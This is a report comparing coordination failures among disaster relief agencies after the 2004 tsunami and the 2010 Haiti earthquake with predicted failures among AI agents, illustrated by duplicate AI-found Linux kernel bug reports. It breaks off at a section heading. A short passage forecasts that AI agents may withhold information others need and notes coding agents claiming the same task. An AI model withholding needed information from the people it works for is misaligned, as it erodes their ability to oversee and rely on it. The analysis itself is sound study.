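# Coordination failures among relief agencies and what they predict for AI agents

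## Who responds to a disaster, and why compare them with AI agents?

After an earthquake, a flood or the outbreak of a war, ministries, United Nations agencies, charities, Red Cross societies and armies bring their own staff, money and plans to the same area, often within days of one another. These organisations answer to different people. Humanitarian coordination is the effort to make their work fit together, and it tends to fail in similar ways each time. Many of the problems that followed the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 had already occurred in almost every large international response since the 1980s, according to the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition's *Coordination of international humanitarian assistance in tsunami-affected countries* (2006).

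Companies and public bodies now deploy AI agents, computer programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, and agents with different owners have begun to interact. Like relief agencies, these agents have no common commander. Relief agencies have been evaluated for decades, but there is much less evidence about how AI agents fail. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that real-world data on agent failures are scarce because most firms discover the failures internally and don't disclose them. This report therefore asks whether the evaluations of relief agencies can help predict coordination failures among AI agents.

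### The responders and their paymasters

A responder is any organisation that acts in a disaster. The host government has the main duty to help its people, but neighbours usually arrive first. In Banda Aceh, the capital of the Indonesian province of Aceh, students, mosque leaders and local charities were running shelters before any international organisation arrived. The Indonesian government and its army came next, followed by international non-governmental organisations (NGOs, mostly charities that deliver relief), foreign armed forces, and finally the UN's offices and shared services. Because these services came last, the UN's assessment team had no priority in using aircraft until the UN air service was flying, while NGOs and foreign armies had brought their own.

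Each UN agency has a mandate, meaning the work it is authorised or expected to do and the people it is authorised or expected to serve. The World Food Programme is responsible for food, UNHCR for refugees and UNICEF for children. The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement divides its work by type of crisis. The International Committee of the Red Cross directs the movement's relief in armed conflict. In a natural disaster, the national society of the affected country leads, or the international federation of those societies does if the national one cannot cope. NGOs range from global organisations such as Oxfam and Save the Children to village groups. Armed forces mostly contribute transport and speed.

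Most public humanitarian money goes from donor governments first to the UN. In 2022, multilateral organisations received 61% of this funding (US$22.8 billion), NGOs 17%, the Red Cross and Red Crescent 6.6%, and pooled funds, into which several donors pay, 6.3%, according to Development Initiatives' *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2023*. The UN then passes much of its share to NGOs as grants, so the UN and NGOs end up spending similar amounts, about $16 billion and $16.8 billion in 2017, according to ALNAP's *What's the shape and size of the humanitarian system?*. Local and national NGOs, which were there first, received only 1.5% of international humanitarian assistance in 2021, according to Devpolicy Blog (2022).

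None of these payments gives anyone authority over the whole relief effort. An NGO answers to its board and donors, and a UN agency answers to its headquarters and member states. A foreign army operates under an agreement between its government and the host government, and the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition found that relief agencies have little influence over those agreements. The host government can turn organisations away, and in March 2005 Indonesia announced that it would screen foreign NGOs to decide which could stay in Aceh. Directing their daily work is harder because it takes staff and information that a government may lack after a disaster. The UN appoints a senior official, the Humanitarian Coordinator, to bring the agencies together, but that official has to earn authority over organisations outside the UN hierarchy.

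Coordination is therefore voluntary, and each organisation decides how far it will let others coordinate it. The evaluators saw arguments for and against this. Having a variety of organisations can help, because a small group that skips the meetings may reach people while the large agencies are still deliberating. But when many agencies respond, one agency's poor work can undermine the work of all the others.

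### OCHA and the clusters

The UN General Assembly laid the foundations of the present relief system in December 1991 with resolution 46/182. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) now handles much of the system's daily work. It convenes relief agencies, circulates information and supports appeals for money, but it does not command the agencies. In 2005 a review commissioned by the head of UN relief concluded, in effect, that the system kept missing needs because too much depended on which responders happened to turn up. The remedy was the cluster, a standing forum for all the responders in one sector, such as health or shelter, with a named lead agency responsible for coordinating it. The first nine clusters covered sectors where responders had often left gaps. They did not cover food, refugees, education or agriculture, where the review's sponsors saw no significant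 gaps. The lead agency may have to fill a persistent gap itself, as "provider of last resort", if nobody else will, though under OCHA (2012) this depends on access, security and funding. OCHA usually chairs the meetings of the different clusters' coordinators.

Responders first tried the clusters after the Pakistan earthquake of 2005, when they set up nine within 24 hours. The tsunami came before that, so the response to it shows what hundreds of organisations did without clusters. By 2024 the clusters were coordinating over 19,000 partner organisations, though some may have been counted twice. Local and national NGOs made up 47% of the partners, international NGOs 30% and UN agencies 7%, according to OCHA's *The Pulse of Humanitarian Coordination 2024* (2025).

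The structure is changing under financial pressure. In June 2025, *The humanitarian Reset* (Chaiban and Waaijman, 2025) proposed reducing eleven clusters and four specialised protection bodies to eight clusters. The Global Protection Cluster reports that the protection bodies had become one global team by February 2026. Late in 2025, the United States pledged an initial $2 billion for the following year and chose to send it through OCHA instead of paying each agency separately (Dawn, *US pledges $2bn for UN aid work with ‘adapt, shrink or die’*). Control of that money could give OCHA leverage it lacked in 2004.

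### The tsunami as a reference case

The tsunami of 26 December 2004 struck 14 countries on two continents. Donors, many of them private citizens, gave more than US$14 billion. Funding for all the world's emergencies had averaged US$5.4 billion a year over the previous five years. In the first month, more than 300 agencies and 17 military forces worked in Aceh alone. NGOs did not have to register at first, so estimates of the number of international NGOs in Indonesia range from about 250 to 400.

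With money on this scale, NGOs that would normally have sought funds from the UN or a donor government had their own, so they had less reason to accept anyone else's plan. By November 2005, NGOs and the Red Cross and Red Crescent had committed US$1,532 million to projects in Indonesia. Institutional donors such as the World Bank and the UN had committed US$1,074 million, the Indonesian government US$1,060 million and individual donor governments US$695 million.

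The tsunami response is a useful case because lack of money cannot explain its failures. When a poorly funded operation leaves people without shelter, the shortage is the obvious explanation, and it is hard to tell how much poor coordination added. Having too much money might explain some of the tsunami failures, however, since an organisation with more than it can spend behaves differently from one that is struggling. Humanitarian aid is now short of money, with donors meeting just over a third of requirements in 2025, according to ALNAP's *Launch of the Global Humanitarian Assistance report (GHA) 2026* (2026).

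Most of what follows about the tsunami comes from one evaluation by the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition, a group of donors, UN agencies, NGOs and research networks. The coalition sent a core team of four to Indonesia, Sri Lanka and the Maldives between September and November 2005, with a national consultant in Sri Lanka. The team spent about two and a half weeks in each country. It consulted more than 350 people, including those at workshops and headquarters interviews. Among them were 93 people from the UN, 71 from international NGOs and the Red Cross, 53 from governments, and 31 each from local NGOs and armed forces. The team checked specific findings from one source against another. A sister team included questions about coordination in its own survey of survivors.

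The evaluators list most of the weaknesses of their evaluation. They arrived nine to eleven months after the disaster, when many international staff had left and there were few written records of the decisions improvised in the first weeks. They describe many of their findings as either views shared by enough respondents to be plausible or judgements from their own experience. They had no agreed benchmark for good coordination, and knew of no earlier study that had weighed its costs against its benefits. OCHA also managed the evaluation and helped to pay for it, although the team worked independently and criticised OCHA freely. An evaluation of this kind is good evidence of what went wrong and how people on the spot explained it, but much weaker evidence of how often things went wrong or how many people suffered as a result.

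### Coordination and four ways it fails

The evaluators define coordination as "the orchestration of effort" towards appropriate, effective, efficient and coherent delivery of relief. The means they list are leadership, a workable arrangement with the host authorities, a division of labour, strategic planning, raising money for joint programmes, managing information, accountability and joint advocacy. They admit that the definition is partly an ideal. A plainer definition, which also fits software, is that coordination is whatever independent parties do to make their separate actions work together.

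Four failures of coordination recur in the relief record:

- **Duplication** occurs when two or more responders do work that only one needed to do. It often goes together with a gap, a need that no responder covers.
- **Withholding** means not passing on information that one holds and that others need.
- **Coordination cost** is the time, money and attention that responders spend on working together instead of on the task. Some cost is unavoidable, and it becomes a failure when it exceeds what the coordination saves.
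- **Mandate conflict** arises when two responders claim the same task or the same people, or when their instructions pull in different directions.

The same four words will serve for AI agents, with "agent" in place of "responder".

### What an AI agent is, and who governs it

An AI agent, in the sense used by Reid and colleagues, is a system built on a large language model, which is AI that takes in and produces text. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The model generates the next step, the software carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, database or payment system, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the task is done. The loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once and stops. It lets the agent try something else when its first attempt fails, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything the agent may do. Words such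 as "plan" and "negotiate" describe the agent's outputs and imply nothing about understanding or intent.

Every agent in this sense has a principal, the person or organisation that authorises it to act and answers for what it does. An insurer is the principal of the agent that handles its claims. When agents with different principals affect one another, who sets the rules becomes a pressing question. In a report written at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

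| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis of trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The owner knows where each agent came from | Agents that sort and resolve a company's internal IT requests |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a common framework, and each governs its own agents | The framework vouches for its members | Contributors' coding agents working on one open-source project |
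| Open environments | No central authority, only standards that participants choose to adopt | Verified case by case, or absent | A stranger's personal agent contacting a company's service agent |

The federated tier resembles international aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore passes between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both sides follow the same international rules. The framework for agents would combine a binding agreement between the organisations with technical infrastructure that their agents share, such as message formats and identity checks.

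A firm can leave the first tier without noticing. As soon as a customer sends an agent to a service system designed for humans, that system becomes part of a larger one that the firm does not govern. Firms less often link agents deliberately. In mid-2026, the businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted, including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, rarely set out to connect their agents. Even in negotiation, it is still mostly the case that only one side uses an agent. Agents from the company Pactum bargain with Walmart's suppliers, but people still bargain for the suppliers.

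### What the two settings have in common

The comparison with relief agencies applies only to AI agents in the federated and open tiers. Agents under one owner are excluded because the owner can rewrite their instructions or switch them off, and nobody had that power over the 300 agencies in Aceh. An agency that joins a cluster and follows its standards is roughly like an agent in the federated tier, while a charity that flies in, tells nobody and starts handing out food is closer to one in the open tier. "Independently developed agents" are agents that different organisations built or deployed and that nobody designed or tested to work together.

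The similarity is one of structure, and it has five parts.

1. **Separate principals.** Each relief agency answers to its own donors and governing body, and each AI agent acts for its own principal. No participant answers to the group.
2. **Partial views.** Early in the tsunami response there was no common assessment of needs, so each agency worked from what its own staff had seen. An organisation that deploys an agent cannot inspect the design or current state of another organisation's agent, and each side keeps its own logs.
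3. **A shared environment.** Relief agencies use the same airstrips, warehouses and local staff, and their competition probably helped to push up the price of air freight to Indonesia. Agents may share a market, a body of code or a file store, where one agent's action changes what the next one finds.
4. **A broadly shared goal.** Responders all want survivors to recover, but they differ over who should help whom, and who should get the credit. Agents with different principals may likewise all need a task to succeed while their principals disagree about how to divide the gains.
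5. **No common superior.** Nobody can order all the participants to do something and expect them to do it. A federated framework can set terms and exclude those who break them, which is more than OCHA could do in 2004, but each organisation still directs its own agents.

These five conditions let us use the record of relief work to predict how AI agents will behave, but how far the comparison holds depends on what causes each failure. Duplication is the easiest failure to observe. If it happens because each agency sees only part of the situation and no one is in charge of them all, independently developed agents should duplicate one another's work too. If it happens because of things peculiar to relief organisations, such as tired staff or the need for a project that donors can see, agents in the same position may avoid it.

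## Why do many responders repeat each other's work and still leave gaps?

Tired staff and the need for visible projects may explain some duplication, but even rested, selfless and equally able responders will double up in some places and miss others if none of them knows where the others are going. Basic probability theory shows how large both problems would be.

### Choosing sites blind

Take M sites that each need exactly one responder, and N responders that each pick one site at random without seeing the others' picks. Any one responder misses a particular site with probability 1 − 1/M. All N of them miss it with probability

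(1 − 1/M)^N

and this is also the share of sites that, on average, nobody reaches. With 100 responders and 100 sites it comes to 0.99^100, or 0.366. There are enough responders to go round, yet about 37 sites get nobody. Another 37 get exactly one responder, and the other 63 responders crowd into the remaining 26 sites.

Call a responder surplus if its site would have had someone anyway. The number of surplus responders is N minus the number of sites that somebody reached, which works out as

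surplus = N − M + gaps.

In this model, if the numbers of responders and sites are fixed, gaps and surplus responders increase together, one for one. A disaster zone can therefore have too many agencies at some sites and too few at others.

Sending more responders helps, though slowly. With 200 responders, 13 sites still get nobody, while 113 responders are surplus. The expected number of empty sites falls below one only with 459 responders. If the responders chose in turn and each could see which sites were taken, 100 would be enough to cover every site.

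Real responders watch the same news and land at the same airport, so they don't choose sites at random. Suppose half of the 100 responders head for one town because it is on television, and the other 50 choose at random as before. The chance that all 50 miss any given other site is 0.99^50, or 0.605, so about 60 sites get nobody. More generally, if a share s of the N responders goes to the same site and the rest choose at random among all M sites, the expected number of sites that get nobody is (M − 1)(1 − 1/M)^((1 − s)N). The table gives this number for 100 sites.

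| Share of responders following the signal | 100 responders | 200 responders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 13 |
| A quarter | 47 | 22 |
| Half | 60 | 36 |
| Three quarters | 77 | 60 |
| Nine tenths | 90 | 81 |

If half of 200 responders follow the same signal, the 200 cover about as many sites as 100 who choose independently.

Limited road access and incomplete maps remove some sites from consideration altogether. If only 30 of the 100 sites are reachable by road, or only 30 appear on the map everyone uses, and 100 responders choose at random among those 30, then 71 sites get nobody. Extra responders can't bring that figure below 70, whereas enough of them would eventually make up for lopsided news coverage.

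The model leaves out that a city may need fifty teams while a hamlet needs none, and that responders arrive over weeks and some ask who is already there. The signal may also be accurate, since the town on television may really be the worst hit. The first few responders to follow it are then right to go and the rest are wasting their time, but none of them can tell which group they are in.

### Port-au-Prince, January 2010

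A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Port-au-Prince, the capital of Haiti, on 12 January 2010. The government put the death toll at 230,000. More than two million people left their homes for camps in and around the capital, for other families' houses or for the countryside. *Inter-agency real-time evaluation in Haiti* (Grünewald and Binder, 2010) counts over 1,000 international organisations that had provided relief by May. The clusters existed by then, so newcomers had somewhere to register. *Health response to the earthquake in Haiti* (de Ville de Goyet, Sarmiento and Grünewald, 2011) reports that 390 agencies, most of them foreign, registered in health alone, and that many more never registered. By comparison, about 180 agencies across all sectors had registered with the UN in Banda Aceh after the tsunami.

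Some of the rush came from the kind of signal that the model describes. De Ville de Goyet and colleagues think there were many small, short medical missions because the earthquake was so visible and Haiti is so close to North America. They add that mass media coverage gives politicians and organisations an almost irresistible reason to be seen helping. American hospitals and universities sent their own teams on a larger scale than after the tsunami or the 2005 Kashmir earthquake.

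The crowding in Haiti was easiest to see in search and rescue. More than 60 foreign teams from 30 countries, with over 1,800 rescuers, rescued 132 people. This was the second-highest total ever for international teams, but only about two people per team. The American teams rescued 34 people at a cost of more than US$40 million. Two poorly equipped teams from Haiti's civil protection service rescued 78, because they were there in the first hours, when people under the rubble are most likely to be alive.

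Most of the foreign teams concentrated on institutions, hotels and residential buildings, and they had good reasons. Many of these buildings were made of reinforced concrete, which tends to leave pockets where people can survive, and many of the occupants were foreigners whom the teams had a duty to look for. But every team had the same reasons, so they favored the same buildings. This is evidence that the teams used the same criteria, but without a count of teams per building, we can't tell how often they searched the same place twice.

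One country sent specialists in child health and childbirth instead of a search team. Its search team was waiting at the airport when officials learned that the journey would take more than 50 hours. De Ville de Goyet and colleagues credit the specialists with saving 150 to 200 lives. The estimate is rough, but even its lower end exceeds the number saved by all the foreign rescue teams combined. The country's public at first opposed the decision. Officials who want to avoid such a reaction have a reason to send a rescue team, no matter how many others are already on their way.

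Grünewald and Binder found that these organisations neglected rural areas, although many of the displaced had gone there. Cluster meetings took place in the capital, and Grünewald and Binder advised coordinators to set aside time in them for places outside it. If responders had chosen where to work at random, the gaps would have been scattered. They were mainly in the countryside, which suggests that responders were choosing by the same criteria.

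A second gap opened at the border with the Dominican Republic. Tens of thousands of Haitians crossed it, many needing urgent surgery. From 18 to 23 January, the health services of the Dominican border provinces were badly overloaded, and key staff worked for ten days without relief. Some countries and NGOs sent teams to the border, but donors gave little support.

Agencies neglected some tasks as well as some places. While they concentrated on injuries in Haiti, the first systems for detecting and controlling infectious disease took two weeks to set up. On the Dominican side, where the emergency was smaller and planning was easier, such measures were in place by the third day. De Ville de Goyet and colleagues observe that no coordinating body had the power to set and enforce priorities, so each organisation followed its own agenda and competed with the others for the same facilities.

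According to Grünewald and Binder, many agencies' assessments didn't examine what Haitian institutions and communities could already do, and agencies came to assume that there was no local capacity at all. As with the missing village, sending in more agencies with the same assumption wouldn't have corrected the error. Agencies have since measured some kinds of overlap directly, as they did for cash aid in Ukraine, but most of the evidence from Haiti is descriptive. Grünewald and Binder spent three weeks in the country and interviewed more than 170 people from institutions and agencies and over 150 other Haitians. De Ville de Goyet and colleagues drew on more than 150 interviews, and their publisher, the Pan American Health Organization, was one of the responders.

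Duplication also does not explain most of the deaths that followed the earthquake. One survey estimated that about 37,000 people survived the building collapses but died of their injuries within six weeks. Haiti had no help from abroad for the first 24 hours, and a better division of labour among agencies that hadn't yet arrived could not have changed that.

The large number of responders also burdened the people who had to receive them. So many flights competed for the capital's airport that responders normally flew to Santo Domingo, the Dominican capital, and continued by road. Unprepared medical groups bypassed coordinators who were already overburdened.

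### The forecast, and a test on Linux

For AI agents, the counterpart of the television report is anything that makes their choices alike, such as shared training data, the same underlying model or the same public list of open tasks. The forecast is that independently developed agents with shared data and similar models will choose the same visible tasks and overload whoever receives the results.

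This could be wrong in two ways. Different instructions and starting points might lead the agents to different tasks, so duplicates would be no more common than expected by chance. Or duplicates might be common but harmless, because a program might discard a repeated result in a fraction of a second, whereas a surplus medical team needs beds, water and a place to land.

Security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, offer a partial test of the model. People who discover a flaw that attackers could exploit can report it to a private mailing list, so that developers can prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. Because the list is private, people who use it to report flaws can't see what others have reported, which puts them in the same position as the responders in the model.

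Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel developer quoted in Willison (2026), says the Linux kernel security list received two or three reports a week around 2024. Over the next year this rose to perhaps ten a week, and the increase consisted of worthless AI-generated text. Since the start of 2026, the list has received between five and ten reports a day. Tarreau says most of these new reports were correct, and there were so many that the team had to bring in more maintainers. He also says duplicate reports were arriving every day, which had never happened before, because two people using the same or slightly different tools would find the same bug.

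Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still directs its development, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in his weekly announcement of 17 May 2026, *Linux 7.1-rc4* (Torvalds, 2026). He said people were spending all their time forwarding reports to the right person, or replying that the bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier. He thought the private list was making the duplication worse, because reporters couldn't see each other's reports.

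The receivers were overloaded, and duplicates added to their work because a person had to read each report to find out whether it was a duplicate. It is harder to tell whether the tools really converged, since more reports would produce more duplicates even if everyone searched at random. Three reports a week can form only three possible duplicate pairs, while fifty can form 1,225. This alone could explain why Tarreau had never seen the problem before.

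Duplicates that arrive on the same day reveal more about where people are searching. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page, the developers' own guide to reporting, warns that several researchers using AI find the same bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. By chance alone, this would be rare. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that a single kernel release in 2026 had more than 1,500 vulnerabilities, compared with about 500 in earlier releases. Ten reports a day form 45 pairs. If there were 1,500 equally easy flaws to find, two reports of the same flaw would arrive on the same day about once a month. For that to happen every other day, the pool would have to contain only about 90 flaws. This rough calculation suggests that the searchers were looking at a small part of what was there.

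It is less clear why their search was so narrow. Torvalds blamed people using "the same tools". If he is right, using different ones might fix the problem. Tarreau remarked that the tools were possibly slightly different, which is more worrying because it implies that agents from different developers would converge as well. Another explanation is that some flaws may be easier for any competent searcher to find, whatever tools they use, just as some survivors are easier to reach, so everyone finds those first. In that case the forecast would still hold, but using a wider variety of models would help less.

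### New rules, and the six months that followed

The kernel developers changed their bug-reporting rules in May 2026. On 9 May, Tarreau posted *Documentation*, a set of changes that explained when reporters should leave out the security team, which bugs need no secrecy and what an AI-assisted report must contain. Torvalds and Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, contributed the rule that reporters must treat any bug found with AI as public. The documentation maintainer accepted the changes three days later.

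By September, under the Linux kernel guide, anyone who found a bug with AI was supposed to have the tool propose a fix, test it themselves, and then send a short plain-text report. They were supposed to keep the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, private and give it to maintainers on request. They were also supposed to have their AI assistant read the page before it started work.

Publishing a report lets the next searcher see that someone has already found the bug, which responders in the model can't see. This only helps if people look. Asking for a tested fix doesn't stop two people from writing the same one, but it shifts more of the work to the sender and gives the maintainer something useful along with the report. Torvalds made this point in his post, telling people to create a patch and add real value to what the AI had found.

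Accounts from the following months don't show whether this worked, because they mostly describe the total volume of reports and fixes rather than the proportion of duplicates. The volume stayed high. In August, Torvalds called the large number of fixes, many prompted by AI review tools, the new normal, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026). In November, he passed on a colleague's claim that fixes in one part of the kernel were coming in faster than new reports, but he thought most other areas hadn't reached that point, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

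Some of the load seems to have moved from the people who sort reports to the people who review fixes. OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026) includes a late-November message in which the maintainer of one of the kernel's file systems described most of a huge batch of bug fixes as AI-generated. That same month, the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes stopped offering reviews outside the areas he maintains. He told *The Register*, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that AI-generated work had gone from something he saw once a week to half of what he saw in review. The May rules may have contributed by asking for a patch with every report, but they can't be the whole cause, because the tools were getting better at writing patches anyway.

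The clearest example of misdirected effort is an obscure driver called vme_user. A driver is the code that lets the kernel operate a piece of hardware, and this one had no users left. People kept finding "security bugs" in it with language models because the code was available to search, even though no user would benefit. On 27 November Kroah-Hartman deleted the driver to stop it wasting everyone's time, as he explained in a message in OpenNET's collection. The kernel guide already advised against sending a maintainer this kind of report about code that had only one maintainer and that nobody had touched for over a year.

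In the same week, Torvalds merged a rewrite of the guide. According to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), reporters now send the fix for an AI-found bug and a description of it to the public lists, and send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers with a pointer to the fix. First-time reporters must send one report and wait for someone to confirm it is in good shape before sending another. Developers will probably drop a report if the reporter leaves their questions unanswered for seven days.

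The new text still gives same-day discoveries as the reason for handling these bugs in public, but this is only weak evidence that the duplicates continued, because most of the rewrite tidied up existing wording. Tarreau's reasons for the rewrite are more informative. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that many of the people writing to the security list had evidently never read the guide, and that he suspected they had found the address on other documentation pages. The rewrite removed the address from those pages. A rule can't change the behaviour of people who never see it, and much the same problem arises when a relief agency skips the cluster meeting.

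The AI agents in the forecast would act with much less supervision than the AI tools in the Linux case, where a person decided to examine the kernel, chose a tool and sent the email. People's choices may therefore explain some of the convergence, since Linux is famous and finding a flaw in it brings credit. The convergence on particular bugs is harder to attribute to those choices, at least where people left the searching to the tool. Autonomous agents could make the problem worse by removing the effort that limits how many reports one person sends. They could also reduce it, because software can check every public report before sending a new one, which a hurried person may not bother to do. But coding agents have been known to claim the same task as one another, so agents that can check won't necessarily do so.

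The test supports the forecast that results will pile up on whoever receives them, but it provides little evidence about gaps, because nobody can list the flaws that everyone overlooked. The Linux kernel guide acknowledges that AI tools can find bugs efficiently in rarely explored areas, so the tools may well have filled old gaps even as many of them searched the same new places.

### When repetition is worth paying for

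Some repetition is useful because a second team at the same site may succeed where the first failed. Suppose each responder succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The first responder at a site adds p to the chance of success there. The second helps only if the first fails, so it adds p(1 − p).

If each responder succeeds with probability p = 0.6, the first at a site raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points and the second raises it by another 24. Sending the second responder to an empty site of equal importance would do two and a half times as much good. Doubling up is better only if the first site matters more than 1/(1 − p) times as much as the empty one. That threshold is 2.5 when p is 0.6 and 10 when p is 0.9. Repetition makes sense when attempts often fail, when one site is far more important than the others, or when there are no empty sites left.

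Haiti met the condition that attempts often fall short of what is needed. The need for medical care so far exceeded the supply that almost any competent team found patients whom nobody else was treating. De Ville de Goyet and colleagues conclude that many of the health organisations that arrived gave significant help, which they call unusual. After the tsunami and the earthquakes in Iran and Pakistan, most such teams were more of a burden than a help. The number of organisations is therefore a poor measure of duplication. Haiti's 390 health agencies were too many to coordinate, but in the first weeks there were probably enough patients for all of them.

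The kernel developers also accept some extra work as insurance against missing a real vulnerability. Their guide tells people who are unsure whether a bug is serious to report it privately, but warns that ordinary bugs sent to the security list take attention away from other reports. This kind of insurance is practical only while the receiver has time to spare, and by May 2026 the security team had none.

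The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for AI agents. If two agents run on the same model and that model can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, both will miss it. Similar agents are likely to choose the same task and to fail at it in the same way, so the agents that repeat each other's work most often would provide the least protection against mistakes. A principal who wants an independent second opinion would do better to choose an agent built on a different model and give it different starting information.

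## Why do responders hold back information that others need?

Responders could avoid much duplication if they knew where others were working. But relief organisations have trouble observing one another's operations, as *Critical Decision-Making Issues in Disaster Relief Supply Management* notes, so they usually depend on others to tell them.

Responders withhold information for at least four reasons. They may be competing for money or for access to the people they hope to serve, so the information gives them an advantage. They may have a duty to protect the people the information describes. Their staff may not have time to write up, translate and send it. Or they may not know that anyone else needs it.

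Outsiders find it hard to tell these causes apart, because in every case the information doesn't arrive. But the causes need different remedies. A donor could pay rivals to share, but the payment would be wasted on an organisation that didn't know who needed its information. It could be dangerous if someone handed over what prisoners had said in confidence to get it.

### Competition for people and money

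After the tsunami, some international NGOs preferred to keep information as "an exclusive entry point to a client population", according to the Tsunami Evaluation Coalition. They used coordination meetings to advertise that exclusivity. If only one NGO knows which families in a village need houses, it is well placed to build them. These NGOs had more than enough money but too few people to spend it on, and many agencies competed for those people. Some NGOs promised work outside their usual expertise and later had to take the promises back. The Coalition doesn't say how many NGOs withheld information this way.

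*The NGO Scramble* (Cooley and Ron, 2002) traces similar behaviour to the contracts that pay for much relief work. The argument has four steps.

1. Donors increasingly hire NGOs and companies through competitive bids for short, renewable contracts. In war relief, three to six months is normal.
2. A new contract means hiring staff, renting offices and leasing equipment, and an organisation can recover these costs only by winning more contracts. In 1995, US government contracts supplied 62% of the revenue of CARE's American branch and 54% of that of Save the Children's.
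3. The donor relies on the contractor for news of the project. An honest report of failure might cost the contractor its renewal, so it has a reason to keep quiet.
4. Every additional competitor makes all the others less secure. Some of them respond by hiding information from their rivals and acting alone, which leads to duplication.

Cooley and Ron think that even honest, well-meaning organisations hold back information because their contracts make it rational to do so.

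Cooley and Ron's first case is Kyrgyzstan in the 1990s, where Western donors hired companies to help reform the economy. One company drafted a tax code, and Kyrgyz politicians filled it with exemptions. Tax revenue fell, yet in 2001 the US aid agency renewed the company's project for the eighth year in a row. Among dozens of projects, Cooley and Ron found only one that a contractor had ended because the Kyrgyz side wasn't complying. Most contractors' head offices told staff to clear project memos and evaluations with them before sending anything to the donor. Contractors for three donors each drafted a plan for pension reform. One official admitted that they should have pooled their resources instead of each spending six months collecting data.

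The second case is a charity that Cooley and Ron call "Refugee Help". It was one of about 200 relief organisations that went to Goma, in what was then Zaire, in 1994 and 1995 to help refugees from Rwanda, and that competed for more than US$1 billion in contracts. Militants responsible for the Rwandan genocide were regrouping around the camps and selling some of the aid. At the height of the crisis, Refugee Help covered 13% of its headquarters costs from its work in Goma. Many of its staff saw the ethical problem, but the organisation never debated it internally or wrote a position paper about it. During one security crisis, another relief group signalled that it would take over the contract immediately if Refugee Help stopped distributing aid even temporarily.

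The Belgian section of Médecins Sans Frontières refused to bid for new contracts in Goma and campaigned against the militants' presence. Cooley and Ron argue that it could protest only because it had given up the contracts. This fits their theory, but it also shows that an NGO under the same pressure could choose differently. Refugee Help's officials also gave other reasons for its silence, including the frantic pace of work and fear that militants would react violently.

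These cases are better evidence that organisations hide bad news from donors than that they hide useful information from one another. In Goma, journalists and human rights groups were already reporting the abuse of aid, so by staying quiet Refugee Help mostly withheld a protest rather than information others lacked. The pension plans are closer to a case of organisations withholding information from one another, but three contractors who never meet may duplicate work without hiding anything. Cooley and Ron say that three case studies, based largely on anonymous interviews, can't settle the matter.

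A theory about contracts also doesn't fit the tsunami well, since many of the NGOs there had their own money. A broader version of the argument fits both cases. Organisations kept quiet when speaking might have lost them something scarce, which was contracts in Goma and people to help in Aceh. Giving NGOs more money therefore won't necessarily make them share information. Money is now scarce again, and the US aid agency has closed, according to *The End of the Age of NGOs* (2025). If Cooley and Ron are right, the NGOs that survive will have more reason to guard what they know.

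### Duty, effort and ignorance

Withholding information is sometimes right. The International Committee of the Red Cross interviews prisoners of war in private and takes any evidence of abuse to the prison commander and the authorities. It makes its findings public only in extreme cases, because it needs access to inspect prisons and prisoners might suffer if their words became public. Cooley and Ron describe this practice in their third case, wartime Bosnia, where UN troops and European monitors also began inspecting prison camps. Military commanders evaded scrutiny by playing the three bodies off against one another. The inspectors might have resisted this better by telling each other which camps had refused them entry, without repeating anything a prisoner had said. An organisation that must keep some facts confidential can often share others.

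A more ordinary obstacle is the effort that sharing information takes. *Post-disaster mental health and psychosocial support* reports that seven support groups working after Japan's 2011 earthquake thought organisations had shared too little information. One group had spent a year getting to know the community and finding people at high risk, and had no time left to build links with other organisations. In Haiti, most coordination meetings took place in English, fewer in French and none in Creole, according to *Medical disaster response*. A Haitian nurse who spoke only Creole would have needed an interpreter to tell a meeting which clinics were still open. Agencies there also had very different policies on sharing data, and ICT4Peace's *Haiti and beyond* recommended that they agree on policies before the next crisis.

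Organisations may also not realise that someone nearby needs what they know. The Tsunami Evaluation Coalition found that agencies wrote a great many reports for their donors and headquarters, at the expense of coordinating with one another. They had already written the information down, but did not send it to the agencies working nearby. The UN also did too little to explain the shared services it offered, so some agencies probably never asked for help that was available.

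Altay and Labonte (2014), in *Challenges in humanitarian information management and exchange*, come closest to showing which of these causes matters most. They searched evaluations of the Haiti response for obstacles to information flow, and concluded that coordination had suffered most from a widespread unwillingness to share and from the low priority agencies gave to information. This suggests that the tsunami finding was not isolated. But they relied on other people's evaluations, and "unwillingness" could describe either an NGO guarding its territory or a hospital protecting its patients.

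### Two forecasts for AI agents

One forecast is that AI agents will share information freely, because they have no careers to protect or donors to impress and can send a message in seconds. If people withhold information mainly because of rivalry and effort, agents working towards a common goal should withhold much less.

The rival forecast is that agents will withhold information wherever their instructions or training do not reward sharing it. Developers train models on text by people, who often use information to bargain, and an agent may copy that behaviour where it makes no sense. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that even agents with a single owner can harm the whole system by pursuing their separate objectives. They also list a failure in which an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what other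 agents know, which resembles ignorance among relief agencies.

Both forecasts leave out the agents' principals. A company may instruct its agent to keep information from a competitor's agent. In that case the agent is working as intended, and it was the company that decided to withhold the information.

### An experiment in which sharing costs nothing

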